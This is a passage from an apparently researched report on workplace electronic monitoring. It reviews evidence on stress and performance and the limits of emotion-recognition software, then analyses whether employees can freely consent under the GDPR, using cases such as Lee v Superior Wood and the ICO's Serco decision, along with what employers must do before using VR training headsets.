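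However, the laboratory studies could better establish cause. Almost all the field studies compared workplaces that already differed or asked workers how much they were monitored. If employers monitor stressful jobs more, as call centres do, some of the stress would exist without the monitoring.

Employers also monitor staff to prevent theft, fraud and idleness. The nearest outcome in the meta-analysis is counterproductive behaviour, which includes wasting the employer's resources, mistreating colleagues and browsing the web instead of working. Monitoring had a slight positive correlation with such behaviour, whereas a deterrent should produce a negative one. This may be because workers who feel distrusted retaliate, or because employers with more misconduct install more monitoring. The measure relied on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues, and it is weak evidence about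 specific controls. A fingerprint clock might still prevent false clock-ins, which an employer could check by comparing its payroll before and after installing one.

In their 2020 draft, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people and found a small gain in task performance (a correlation of 0.11). The version they published in 2022 found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. In the draft, overall performance was slightly better where employers monitored for safety or record-keeping (0.16), but no better where they gave no reason (−0.07, which could be chance). Workers tended to find monitoring stressful whatever its purpose, but had better attitudes to it when it was more open and less invasive.

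König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, also judges the overall effect on performance to be neutral, though he worked on the 2022 meta-analysis with Siegel, so his view is not entirely independent. He suggests that the average effects may be small because opposite effects cancel out. Regular monitoring might help one call-centre agent notice her mistakes but make another too nervous to think clearly. *The Invisible Eye?* provides some evidence that monitoring can help. One of its two field studies found better call quality where performance was assessed more often.

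### Which features make monitoring better or worse?

In Siegel's meta-analysis, feedback made the clearest difference to stress. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the monitoring system gave workers feedback and about zero when it did not. In the example with 2,000 workers, this correlation would put about 610 monitored workers and 390 unmonitored workers in the more stressed half. Job satisfaction was also lower with feedback. It seemed lower with performance targets too (a correlation of −0.25, compared with −0.08 without them), but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure of a difference.

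This is awkward for employers, because feedback is also what made the vehicle cameras useful. The kind of feedback may explain both findings. A driver who reviews a clip with a supervisor gets an explanation and can respond, while the technician whose activity score drops while she is reading gets only a number. This is a guess, because the meta-analysis compared systems with and without feedback, not different kinds of feedback.

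Who can see the data also matters. Mauren Wolff and Cornelia Niessen put workplace scenarios to 886 people, according to FAU's *Article published* (2025), a notice from their German university. When managers could see the monitoring data, people felt that it invaded their privacy more, worried more about being judged and were less willing to accept the system. An employer could cheaply address these concerns by showing the technician her own training errors and telling her supervisor only that she passed. But the participants were responding to scenarios, and they might get used to monitoring in a real workplace or come to dislike it more.

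Good intentions and consultation may do less to reduce the stress of monitoring than employers hope. Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), collected 391 questionnaires from workers at 29 industrial companies in Germany. More monitoring was associated with more stress. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the link was not found to be weaker where workers thought the monitoring was there to help them develop, where team leaders involved them in decisions, or where they had an influential works council, a body elected by employees to represent them. Earlier laboratory studies had found that participation helped. With only 29 companies, all of which had volunteered, the survey could easily have missed a modest benefit.

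Very little of this research involved headsets. Half the studies in the 2022 meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier, before today's headsets existed. Its search terms included smartphones, smartwatches, tablets and wearables, but not headsets, virtual reality or smart glasses. The VR experiment with a computer-generated co-worker tested the influence of a colleague, not of monitoring. Applying the stress figures to the technician's headset is therefore an extrapolation. Her headset could be more stressful than a keystroke counter because it tracks her body and gaze, or less stressful because she wears it for only an hour.

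### Can software recognise emotions?

Researchers can test a fatigue detector against an observable event, such as a vehicle drifting out of its lane. Emotion recognition software, which vendors sell as a way to infer feelings from the face, voice or body, is harder to test. Researchers can ask people what they felt, but people may not know or may not say. They can also ask observers to label recordings, but a high score then means only that the software agrees with the observers, who may be wrong.

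Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues set out the main scientific objection in a 2019 review of research on facial expressions. People don't make the same face every time they feel a given emotion, and the same face can go with different emotions or with none. Culture and circumstances also change how people express what they feel. If the technician scowls at a wiring diagram, she may be angry or just concentrating, so software that detects the scowl perfectly could still be wrong to infer anger.

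High accuracy figures do not necessarily answer this objection. The headset study by Jarin and colleagues reported high scores for detecting stress from faces, but it relied on self-reports from 20 people. The programs may have learned how those people's faces generally moved rather than how to detect when a worker is becoming stressed.

Voice analysis has similar problems. A researcher told GAO that tone recognition software in call centres could penalise workers for not sounding cheerful even when cheerfulness would be inappropriate. A telephone nurse telling a caller to go to hospital, for example, should sound serious. The researcher also warned that the software can wrongly penalise people with accents. Another said that emotion monitoring may be more likely to misread workers of some races as expressing negative emotions. One study that GAO reviewed warned that such tools could flag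 women as behaving inappropriately when they disagree with a manager, and that an employer could then use the data to justify firing them. These warnings don't establish how often the software makes such mistakes at work.

A vendor could more defensibly claim that its software measures only how someone sounds, not what she feels. That would give up most of what "emotion recognition" implies, and an employer should then call the result a tone score. Averaging over hundreds of calls, another defence a vendor could offer, evens out random errors but not bias. If the software scores an agent 10 points too low on every call because of her accent, her average over 500 calls will still be 10 points too low, and her manager will have more confidence in it.

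Burger King's assistant avoids part of the problem by detecting set phrases, since a worker can check whether she said them but has no comparable way to prove that she wasn't annoyed.

### Discipline, illness and playing to the sensor

Some harms come from how employers later use the data. Seven of the 11 organisations GAO interviewed said employers could use monitoring tools for purposes they were not designed for. Representatives of a trade association said most such tools were built for safety and security and could be bad at measuring productivity. All 11 organisations thought employers could misread productivity data. GAO gives the example of a hotel housekeeper who can't finish a room because there are no clean towels. She could explain this to a supervisor on her floor, but software may record only that she was slow, and she may get a reprimand. These are reported concerns and don't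 show how many workers employers have wrongly disciplined.

Monitoring can also reveal illness, though researchers have measured what the technology can do and not the harm that may follow. One study in GAO's review found that sensors in a steering wheel could identify heart problems and sleepiness, which can be signs of heart disease and sleep apnoea. A driver might welcome the warning. But if the same alert goes to his employer, the company may learn about his heart problem before his doctor does, even if he tells the company nothing about his health.

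Monitoring software can harm workers even if it never infers a diagnosis. An advocacy group told GAO that some people with disabilities are afraid to ask for adjustments to their work and may then look like low performers. A researcher said that older workers who need frequent breaks may skip them so that the software doesn't flag them as unproductive. One study suggested that older workers struggle with the targets because employers may have set the targets using data from too few older workers. In each case, an employer could think it was measuring effort when it was partly measuring health or age.

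Workers and unions told GAO that monitoring may also discourage people from forming a union. Unions have an interest in making this argument, but it is plausible because location and message logs could reveal who met whom. Any such effect is hard to measure because researchers would have to estimate how many meetings monitoring prevented.

Workers also change their behaviour to get better results from monitoring. GAO describes people jiggling a mouse to meet arbitrary activity targets, but does not measure how common this is. Bell and colleagues explain that the camera vendor normally adjusts its triggers over time, because drivers learn to "drive softer" and set off the camera less often. A driver who brakes gently while texting may thus appear to have improved. For their own measurements, they kept the triggers fixed and more sensitive than usual, and checked one randomly chosen clip per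 vehicle per day. They also mention a study of ambulance crews in which a sensor recorded whether drivers had fastened their seat belts. Some drivers may have fastened the belt behind their backs, so the sensor recorded it as fastened even though it would not protect them in a crash.

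## Can an employee freely consent?

Drivers who fasten the seat belt behind their backs are secretly refusing to be monitored. A worker can refuse openly by withholding consent, but this protects her only if her employer has to accept her answer. European regulators think most employees can't safely refuse, so in their view most employers shouldn't rely on consent.

### Testing a compulsory headset against the five conditions

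Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must be able to withdraw it at any time. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains these conditions in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Suppose the technician must pass a VR course to keep working on high-voltage equipment. Before it starts, her employer asks for her consent to record her movements and gaze.

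The technician's consent is **freely given** only if she can refuse without suffering for it. The Board gives the example of a lifestyle app that asks to use a phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need. A user agrees but later withdraws her consent, and the app then works only partly. The Board concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must delete the movement data. By the same reasoning, if the technician's course doesn't need gaze records but she gets a worse course without them, her consent is invalid. The headset does need head tracking to draw the scene. Asking her to consent to it is misleading because she can't turn it off, so the employer should rely on another legal basis.

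To be **specific**, consent must be given separately for each stated purpose. The technician might agree to a replay of her own mistakes but not to the use of the same recording in her appraisal or in the vendor's next product, so a single box covering all three would not meet this requirement. If the employer later thinks of a fourth use, it must ask again or find another legal basis. The Board regards a phrase such as "improving users' experience" as usually too vague to count as a purpose.

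**Informed** consent requires an employee to know at least who the controller is, what data it wants and why, and that she can withdraw consent. Where relevant, the employer must also tell her about automated decisions and the risks of sending her data abroad. If the training vendor wants to rely on her consent for its own purposes, the request must name the vendor.

Consent is **unambiguous** when she does something that clearly means yes. Putting on the headset doesn't count, and neither does leaving a pre-ticked box ticked or accepting the general terms of use. A gesture can count, since the Board accepts even waving at a smart camera if people know what the wave means. A headset could let her agree by pinching her fingers, provided it also offers a clear way to decline.

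Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The European Data Protection Board rejects an arrangement in which a music festival takes consent with one click but makes people phone a call centre in office hours to withdraw it. Likewise, a technician who agreed with a pinch inside the headset shouldn't have to write to the personnel department to withdraw. Once she withdraws, the employer must stop the recording and delete the data it holds, unless another legal basis already covers it. The employer can't respond to her withdrawal by switching to another basis. But whatever it lawfully did before she withdrew stays lawful, so withdrawing might not undo a score that her supervisor has already used.

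A careful designer could meet four of these conditions with better screens and settings, but could not make a compulsory course optional. The employer also has to prove that the consent was valid, and a log showing that she pinched to agree at 10:14 doesn't prove that she could have refused.

### The argument from unequal power

The Board took over its position on employees from its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, which set it out in *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work* (2017). The argument in the two documents runs roughly as follows:

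1. Consent is valid only if a person can refuse it, or later withdraw it, without detriment.
2. Employees depend on their employer for their living, and the employer decides whom to promote, discipline or dismiss.
3. People in that position will usually suffer for refusing, or have reason to fear that they will.
4. Employees therefore usually can't refuse freely, so their agreement is usually not valid consent.
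5. Employers therefore need a different legal basis for most of what they do with employees' data.

The first premise is a rule of law and the second is hard to deny, so the argument depends mainly on the third. That premise holds if employees fear punishment, even if the employer would never punish anyone. The Board doubts that an employee could respond freely to a request to switch on workplace cameras "without feeling any pressure to consent". A kind manager doesn't solve this, because the technician can't be sure how he will treat her next year, or who will replace him. The Working Party thinks detriment is especially likely when an employer tracks behaviour over time, as it does when it records a series of training sessions.

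The third premise is also a generalisation, and both documents allow exceptions. The Board limits them to "exceptional circumstances" in which employees face no adverse consequences at all, whether or not they consent.

One objection is that the technician accepted her wages and hours under the same unequal power, yet nobody thinks that her employment contract is void. But lawmakers set minimum pay and maximum hours because they expect people who need a job to accept bad terms. And even if her consent to the recording isn't free, the employer can still record her if it can justify doing so on other grounds.

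A second objection is that regulators are being paternalistic towards adults who may want what the employer is offering. A technician might enjoy watching a replay of her own gaze, and nothing in the argument prevents her employer from offering this or her from accepting it. But the employer still needs a good reason to collect the data, since the Board holds that even valid consent doesn't legitimise collecting data that the stated purpose doesn't require.

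The Board rejects the argument that a customer's consent is free because a competitor offers the same service without the tracking. An employer who says that anyone who dislikes the headset can work elsewhere has an even weaker argument, because changing jobs is much harder than changing streaming services.

### What people feared about a voluntary app

*Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for the third premise. The researchers held six focus groups with 15 people from ten organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India, though a scheduling problem left one group with a single person. They asked participants to imagine that their employer had introduced Amellio, an invented app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and tells workers about their own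 wellbeing. In the scenario, using the app was voluntary, but managers encouraged it.

Even this mild arrangement made people uneasy. Some participants expected workers to agree to avoid disappointing a manager or damaging the relationship. Others thought that accepting a job already carries an expectation of saying yes. Chowdhary and colleagues also proposed a meeting where workers could raise concerns with their manager and one of the app's developers, but several participants thought this would make matters worse. One, with experience as a union organiser, said that attending would mark her out as having concerns. Another had objections related to being autistic and did not want to explain them because that would mean telling a manager about being autistic.

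One software developer disagreed, seeing coercion only if the employer singled people out, and thought a general offer to all staff would be fine. Participants also disagreed about the standard the researchers used, which comes from the sexual health organisation Planned Parenthood. It requires consent to be enthusiastic as well as free, informed, specific and reversible. Two participants said they often accept data collection without enthusiasm because they want the service. Their objection seems right for most software, and the GDPR doesn't require enthusiasm either.

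The study involved only fifteen people discussing an imaginary app, so it can't establish how many workers feel pressured. The researchers also recruited through organisational mailing lists and personal contacts, and sought out people with experience of privacy, law or AI, who may be more suspicious than most. The study is more useful for showing how pressure can arise without anyone giving an order. Calling a system voluntary, as Amazon does with its delivery glasses, therefore answers only part of the objection.

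### Three ways a yes could be real

The regulators make an exception when employees who refuse get an equal alternative. In the Board's example, a film crew will be working in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they agree to appear in the background. Anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the filming ends. Employees can consent freely in this case because they lose nothing by refusing.

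For the technician, an equal alternative could be practice on a real cabinet with the power off, leading to the same certificate in the same paid hours. It wouldn't be equal if she had to wait four months for it while her colleagues qualified. Often it's simpler to use the same headset and course with the recording turned off. An employer that says it can't offer this should have to explain which part of the training depends on keeping the data. Small rewards don't automatically stop consent from being free. The Board allows some incentives, and doesn't count it as detriment when a shopper who withdraws consent gets ordinary discounts instead of personalised ones. A bonus for wearing the headset would be harder to defend, because people who need the money would find it hardest to refuse.

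A second reply is that consent can be real when only the worker benefits. The best case is a fatigue alarm that wakes a driver and stores nothing, since the employer learns nothing it could use. Amellio was meant to be similar, but participants didn't believe it would stay that way. One asked why a manager would encourage the app if only workers gained from it. The union organiser pointed out that even if the employer couldn't read the results, it might see who had opened the app. An employer that holds the data could also change its mind about using it, so the claim that only the worker benefits needs technical backing, such as storage on a device the employer can't open.

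The third reply is that a worker can refuse freely if her managers can't see the refusal, much as a secret ballot protects voters. An outside trainer could ask the technician for her choice and tell her supervisor only that she passed. She then needn't fear disappointing him, provided the records don't reveal her choice. If 12 people took the course and the supervisor's dashboard shows gaze charts for only 11, he can tell who refused.

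When a supervisor can see who refused to share data, employees can feel pressure to consent even if nobody punishes refusal. Suppose four technicians would score 90, 80, 70 and 60 on a gaze test, and each may choose whether to show the supervisor her score. If none of them does, he can only assume that each scored about the average, 75. The two best therefore gain by showing theirs. He now assumes that the other two average 65, so the technician with 70 shows hers as well. He can then work out that the remaining technician scored lowest, even though she kept her score private. Real supervisors don't reason so neatly, but similar inferences can soon make it hard to keep an optional score private. Hiding who refused wouldn't help here, because the supervisor could see whose scores were missing. The employer would instead have to keep all individual scores from him.

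All three replies work best for optional extras. They are little help to an employer that wants data on everyone, because it can't let people opt out and still have complete records.

### Why a longer notice doesn't help

Even a worker who can refuse without fear can't make an informed choice about consequences that nobody can foresee. A technician may understand that her headset records where she looks, but neither she nor her employer can know what software will be able to infer from that recording in five years.

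*Virtual Reality Data and Its Privacy Regulatory Challenges*, a Note in the California Law Review, develops this point for consumers. Its case study is the privacy policy that Oculus, Facebook's VR company, adopted in October 2020. Consent rules are based on the idea that people know best what is private about them and can decide whether to share it. But a VR company may learn things from users' eye movements and gait that the users don't know themselves. In one study the Note cites, children imitated an avatar's actions, such as dancing, while researchers recorded their movements. A program then identified the autistic children with a success rate of 80% or more. A parent who read an accurate notice, such as "we record your body movements", would probably not have realised that the recordings could be used to identify autism.

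Adding more text makes this worse in one way, because people stop reading. The Board warns of click fatigue, in which repeated requests lose their effect as warnings. More text also can't list inferences that nobody has discovered yet. According to the Note, no VR company could comply if regulators required it to list every way it might personalise the experience, but if regulators accept broad phrases such as "personalize our Oculus Products", users don't know what they are agreeing to.

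The Note proposes going beyond text, with adjustable privacy settings and pictures that show the risks. For the technician, this could mean a replay that shows her gaze as a trail across the cabinet, next to what the program inferred from it and a switch to turn the recording off. She would learn more from ten seconds of this than from six privacy documents. But a picture can show her only what a program infers today, and the switch won't help if she is afraid to use it.

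Some participants in the focus groups wanted consent to be an ongoing process. One suggested that a service should remind people after several years to review their privacy agreement, and another wanted a button for saying no, because closing the window isn't a clear answer. Chowdhary and colleagues also heard requests for evidence that the technology works and for something like a nutrition label listing its risks. Reminders are sensible because they let workers reconsider when new inferences become possible, but by then the employer may hold years of recordings.

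The dilemma is less severe for an employer than for Oculus, because an employer that limits what it keeps doesn't have to predict every possible inference. A technician can understand a short notice such as "We check whether you opened the right breaker, and delete the movement data when the session ends", and the notice will still be accurate in five years. The information problem comes mostly from keeping data in case it turns out to be useful, so employers can solve it by deleting the data but not by explaining more.

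The Note is less convincing on recruitment. It suggests that an employer assessing candidates in VR would probably comply with the GDPR if they consented to the profiling. But the Board's guidelines, which the Note uses to define explicit consent, apply their warning about unequal power to "current or future employees". A candidate who wants the job is no freer to refuse than an employee. People may also behave differently in VR, as the Note acknowledges. In one experiment it describes, about one in ten participants obeyed an instruction to jump off a virtual cliff. An employer that took this as a sign of recklessness would be judging candidates on their response to a danger they knew was not real.

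### A sawmill worker who refused

Jeremy Lee's case shows what can happen when an employee refuses. Lee was a casual worker at a sawmill in Queensland, Australia, for just over three years. In October 2017 his employer, Superior Wood, announced that staff would have to clock in and out with fingerprint scanners. Lee attended the meeting where staff registered their fingerprints but did not register his, according to the appeal decision by the Fair Work Commission, Australia's employment tribunal (*Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd*, 2019). He continued to sign the paper attendance book.

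Lee said he was worried about who would control the data and whether outsiders could get it. The company gave him a document in which the scanner's supplier stated that the data could only be used to link a payroll number to a clocking time. The company also told him that "he had a decision to make". In January 2018 he received one spoken warning and two written ones. He wrote to propose a solution that would let him keep both his job and his data, but he lost his job on 12 February.

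The supplier's proposal offered swipe cards and key fobs as alternatives to the scanners, and the Commission found no evidence that Superior Wood had considered them. The paper book also stayed in use for months after Lee's dismissal. The company argued that the scanners would show who was on site in an emergency, and the Commission accepted that they offered some safety benefit. But when a fire alarm went off in January 2018, with both systems running, staff relied on the paper records.

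A single commissioner first ruled against Lee. She agreed that he was entitled to withhold his consent, but held that the company could dismiss him for breaking a reasonable workplace policy. Three members of the Commission overturned her decision on 1 May 2019. They held that privacy law required consent before the company collected a fingerprint, so ordering Lee to provide one without his consent was unlawful. They reasoned that nobody has a real right to consent without also being able to refuse. They added that any consent given after the threat of dismissal would probably not have been genuine.

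The first ruling gave Lee a right to refuse that he could use only by losing his job. The appeal corrected that, but late and for only one person. Of roughly 400 employees in the company's group, Lee was the only one who sought an alternative to giving a fingerprint. The Commission also held that the Privacy Act stopped regulating how the employer used or disclosed a fingerprint once it was in an employee record, so refusing at the start was the only real protection the Act gave him.

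Although Lee won, a commissioner refused to reinstate him, partly because Lee had called the company's director "deceitful, and dishonest". The commissioner instead awarded him 24,117.08 Australian dollars plus pension contributions, in effect the legal maximum, but Lee put his lost income at more than 72,000 dollars. Lee also wanted a ruling that he owned his biometric data, and he challenged the decision even though it was in his favour, but the Federal Court of Australia dismissed that challenge in *Lee v Fair Work Commission* (2020). In May 2020, more than two years after his dismissal, the Fair Work Commission cancelled the refusal to reinstate him and ordered a new hearing on the remedy, because the commissioner had ignored his good record and long unemployment (*Jeremy Lee v Superior Wood Pty Ltd*, 2020). A colleague who saw what happened to Lee might reasonably decide to give the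 company a fingerprint to avoid the same experience.

### Workers who went along

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in the United Kingdom, and its associated trusts used face recognition and fingerprint scans to check attendance at 38 sites. More than 2,000 staff complied, but Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Bans Serco Leisure's Use of Facial Recognition for Employee Attendance* reports that Serco presented the scans as a requirement for getting paid. The company did not offer staff another method, although ID cards or fobs would have been less intrusive.

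On 23 February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, ordered the organisations to stop (*Serco Leisure Operating Limited and relevant associated Trusts*, 2024). The decision covered more than consent. According to *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, Serco had established neither a lawful basis for the scans nor the additional condition that UK law requires for biometric data. Having 2,000 people scan their faces or fingers did not give Serco a lawful basis. Unlike Lee, these workers got a result without anyone losing a job over it, but only after the company had taken their data.

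In March 2021, Vice reported that Amazon's delivery drivers in the United States had to sign a biometric consent form, which covered AI cameras in their vans, or lose their work. The form allowed the use of a driver's photograph to confirm who was driving. A login or a PIN could have done this, though less reliably. Drivers work for delivery contractors rather than for Amazon itself, which leaves them with even less power to negotiate. In Europe, the regulators' argument would still apply to this arrangement, because the Working Party extends it to every employment relationship, including freelance work. Such a form can still be useful to a company where the law requires a signed release, as in Illinois.

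Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had asked staff who trained its chatbot, Grok, to film their faces, and that some had declined. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that managers had described giving face and voice data as part of the job, and that the consent form granted xAI a perpetual licence. Some staff were evidently able to refuse at first, but a perpetual licence is incompatible with consent that a person can withdraw.

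JPMorgan had planned to make fingerprint or eye scans optional for staff entering its new New York headquarters, but then told them the scans were required, the Financial Times reported in October 2025. Some employees could still get an exemption and use a badge. The bank has a stronger security interest than a sawmill does, since a thief can use a stolen badge. But if badges are safe enough for exempt employees, the bank needs to explain why they aren't safe enough for others who object. The accounts of Amazon, xAI and JPMorgan come from the press, not from a court or regulator that heard both sides.

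In all five cases the employer could probably have collected a signature or a scan from almost everyone, so the number of employees who agree is very weak evidence of whether they consent freely.

### What could replace individual consent?

Collective agreement addresses the imbalance. A union or works council can refuse without exposing any one worker, hire an expert to examine the software, and demand that the employer delete gaze data after each session. The GDPR lets countries set more specific rules for employees' data by law or by collective agreement. But individual workers lose their veto. A vote at the sawmill might well have favoured the scanners, and Lee would then have had to accept his colleagues' decision. Many workers have no union or works council. Where they do, representatives may trade privacy for pay, which could suit most members but not the autistic colleague whose movements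 the software misreads.

A **necessity test** checks whether the employer needs the data and whether something less intrusive would do. The Working Party wants employers to apply such a test before they start monitoring, whatever legal basis they use. It suggests that they limit where they monitor, exclude data such as personal files and messages, and monitor less often, for example by sampling instead of recording continuously. The employer, which knows the system and can change it, has to do this work, so the test also protects workers who would never dare to object.

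But the test doesn't require her agreement, and her objection counts for little once the employer shows that it needs the recording. The employer also makes the first assessment of that need, and reasonable people can disagree about the same facts. In Lee's case, the first commissioner had "no hesitation" in finding the scanners reasonably necessary, because the group wanted a single payroll system. The three members who heard the appeal thought the scanners were convenient, but said the company couldn't call them necessary without having considered swipe cards. An employer may not learn that its assessment was wrong until a regulator or tribunal intervenes, as happened to Serco after it had scanned staff at 38 sites.

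A **ban** protects employees even if they are afraid to refuse and their employer is careless. If the law forbade employers to keep gaze recordings, nobody would have to ask the technician for permission, and her supervisor couldn't hold a refusal against her. Bans suit practices that do serious harm or don't work, because little is lost by stopping them. But they also stop uses that some workers want. A broad ban on analysing drivers' faces would remove the fatigue alarm along with the score, and a ban on recording speech could take live captions away from a deaf employee. Lawmakers can write exceptions, but each one gives vendors a reason to relabel a product so that it fits.

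Consent can also remain as a second safeguard, required in addition to necessity. Under the Australian rule in Lee's case, the company could collect a fingerprint only if the worker agreed and the collection was reasonably necessary. The drawback is that one person can hold up a system that everyone else accepts, so the employer must keep an alternative ready. At the sawmill, that would have been a swipe card, which the supplier already sold. On a headset course, it would be a recording switch that the trainee controls and whose setting the supervisor can't see.

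## What do the GDPR and UK law require of an employer?

An employer that can't rely on consent must name a purpose for the recording, find another legal basis and be able to prove that it needs the data. Suppose the technician's power company wants all 500 of its technicians to practise shutting down a high-voltage cabinet in VR, with eye tracking switched on so that trainers can check whether each trainee looked at the voltage indicator before reaching inside. Whether this is lawful under the GDPR depends on several decisions the company makes before the first session. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so an employer there has to make nearly all of the same decisions.

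### Purposes come before data

An employer needs a legal basis for each purpose it uses personal data for, so it can't rely on a single one for the headset as a whole. It has to list its purposes and then work out what data each one needs.

| Purpose | Data it needs | Likely legal basis | How long the company needs the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the scene | Head, hand and gaze positions | Legitimate interests | A fraction of a second |
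| Debriefing the trainee | Replay of one attempt, with gaze | Legitimate interests, if the replay proves necessary | Until the debrief ends |
| Certifying her | Steps right or wrong, date, result | Legal obligation | Until the next certificate, or longer if safety law says so |
| Improving the course | Totals per step for the whole group | Legitimate interests | As long as the course runs |
| Appraising staff | Gaze and hesitation scores | Probably none | |
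| Developing the vendor's products | Recordings | Probably none | |

Companies tend to think of the last two purposes after the recordings exist. The GDPR allows an employer to reuse data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, or if consent or a specific law covers it. A technician who wore the headset for electrical safety training wouldn't expect the recording to affect her bonus, so using it for appraisal would very likely fail the compatibility test.

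The list also shows how little data the company needs to keep. If each of the 500 technicians does two 20-minute sessions a year and the headset takes 90 gaze readings a second, the course generates 108 million gaze readings a year (500 × 2 × 1,200 × 90). If the shutdown has 12 steps, the course also generates 12,000 step results. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, the company may hold only the data its purposes require, and certification requires only the step results.

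Many employers seem not to realise that they are processing personal data, and a manager who thinks the GDPR doesn't apply won't list the purposes of the processing. In *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, a study of ten EU countries, Gaudio and Nogarede (2025) cite an OECD survey in which 69% of managers said that their firm's algorithmic systems did not process workers' personal data. They find this very unlikely, given how broadly the law defines personal data.

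### Choosing a legal basis

A 1989 EU directive requires employers to give workers adequate health and safety training, and every member state has made it national law. The company can therefore rely on a legal obligation to record that the technician took and passed the course. It can't rely on that obligation to record her gaze, because the directive requires training and doesn't mention eye tracking.

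Her employment contract doesn't provide a legal basis either. The EU Court of Justice accepts this basis only for data that is objectively indispensable to carrying out the contract, and gaze data isn't, because technicians shut down cabinets for decades without it. That leaves legitimate interests as the basis for the debrief. A publicly owned utility may not be able to use this basis, because public authorities can't rely on it for their official tasks and must instead point to a task that the law gives them.

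Legitimate interests come with a three-part test, which the company should apply to the gaze replay separately from the rest of the course.

The **interest** is easy to establish because preventing electrocution is a very strong reason, and the company can describe the accident it wants to prevent. An aim such as "improving workforce performance" would be too vague to test anything against.

**Necessity** is harder to show, because a trainer could instead ask each trainee to read the voltage aloud before opening the breaker. This would show that she had looked, without recording her eye movements. The company needs some reason to believe that a gaze replay teaches more. It could find out by training 50 technicians with the replay and 50 without, then testing them all three months later on a real cabinet with the power off. Groups of 50 would reveal only a large difference, but a company that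 looked for a benefit and found none would still struggle to call the tracking necessary.

In the **balancing** test, the company weighs the interest against how the recording could affect the technician, how much it reveals and what she would reasonably expect. She expects a trainer to watch her train, but not that her supervisor will later have a chart of her eye movements. The replay could therefore pass if the company deletes it after the debrief, but would probably fail if it sends the replay to her supervisor.

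Regulators offer little help with this weighing. Gaudio and Nogarede point out that the European Data Protection Board, in its draft guidelines on legitimate interests, says employment will probably need a different assessment from a customer relationship but doesn't explain how the assessment would differ. The older EU guidance on work, from 2001 and 2017, does not mention AI.

If the company relies on legitimate interests, the technician also has a right to object for reasons to do with her own situation. The company must then stop using her data for that purpose unless it has compelling grounds that override hers. It's hard to imagine what those grounds would be for a replay meant to help her. If the course has a recording switch, the company can let her use it to turn recording off.

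### Is gaze data "sensitive"?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of certain sensitive kinds of data unless an exception applies. It covers biometric data only when an organisation uses it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". The GDPR's general definition of biometric data also includes data that merely allows identification. A movement recording that could single out one technician among 500 may therefore be biometric data but fall outside Article 9, as long as the company uses it only to assess the steps she performs. Article 9 would apply if the headset recognised her by her iris when she logged in, or if the vendor matched her movements to earlier sessions to identify her. The UK regulator, the ICO, makes the same distinction.

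The purpose requirement sensibly stops every staff photograph from counting as sensitive data just because a program could turn it into a face template. But it suits passports and door locks better than headsets. The technician's employer already knows who she is. The risk is that it will use her gaze data to judge her health or competence, which a rule about identification doesn't address.

Health data is also on the Article 9 list, without any requirement about purpose. Lawyers can read it in two ways.

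On the narrow reading, a gaze recording becomes health data only when someone uses it to learn about the technician's health. The European Data Protection Board took roughly this position in its guidelines on video cameras. Under those guidelines, footage of a person in a wheelchair is not automatically sensitive, but it becomes so if a company analyses it to work out who has a disability.

On the wide reading, data counts as health data if someone could deduce a condition from it, whatever the company intended. The Court of Justice moved towards this reading in a 2024 case about an online pharmacy (C-21/23), where it treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though a customer might have been buying them for somebody else.

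The wide reading has better support in the Court's rulings, but it is difficult to apply to sensors. An order for a medicine points fairly directly to an illness, while a gaze recording points to one only if somebody runs a program on it, and the program may be poor. Taken to its limit, the wide reading would also make every office camera a source of health data, because a limp shows up on video. A headset would need an Article 9 exception merely to sharpen the image where the wearer is looking. Courts will probably not go that far. Under either reading, the company holds health data if its dashboard lists a label such as "possible fatigue" or "irregular eye movement" beside the technician's name.

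The company would then need an exception, and few fit. One covers duties and rights under employment law, but only where a law or collective agreement authorises the processing and protects the worker. Another covers occupational medicine, under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy. The company's doctor could perhaps screen technicians for a condition that makes high-voltage work dangerous. A training vendor that sends fatigue scores to a supervisor fits neither exception, and explicit consent has the same weakness here as consent usually has at work. The practical answer is to turn off any feature that produces such labels and to delete the recording before anybody can add them.

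### The impact assessment

An employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when its use of data is likely to create a high risk. European regulators list nine warning signs and normally expect a DPIA when two are present. The VR course has at least three, since it scores people, those people are employees, and the technology is fairly new.

The company must describe the processing in the assessment, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks to the technicians and state what it will do about each. It must consult its data protection officer if it has one and, where appropriate, ask the technicians or their representatives for their views. It must do all this before the processing starts. A company that has already bought 60 headsets and signed a three-year contract tends to conclude that using them is acceptable.

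The list of risks is the useful part, provided it names particular people and events. A supervisor may read a four-second pause as a lack of nerve, so the company sends him the result without the timings. The vendor may keep copies, so the company runs the headsets offline and has somebody check the network traffic instead of trusting the contract. An analyst may recognise individuals from their movement data even without names, so no movement file leaves the headset. The eye tracker may give wrong readings for a technician with a squint, so the company fails nobody because of gaze alone.

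Writing "Risk: privacy. Measure: encryption" would complete the same section of the form but wouldn't protect the technician from any of these risks. If the company can't reduce a serious risk, it has to consult the regulator before going ahead. The regulator then has eight weeks to reply and can extend that by six.

### Informing staff and negotiating with the works council

The company must give technicians the essential information by the time the headset starts collecting their data. This includes who the controller is, each purpose and its legal basis, any legitimate interest the company relies on, who receives the data, how long the company keeps it, and what rights technicians have. Agency technicians must receive it too. Amazon did not reliably give temporary workers at its French warehouses the privacy policy before the scanners began recording them, which contributed to the fine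 described below.

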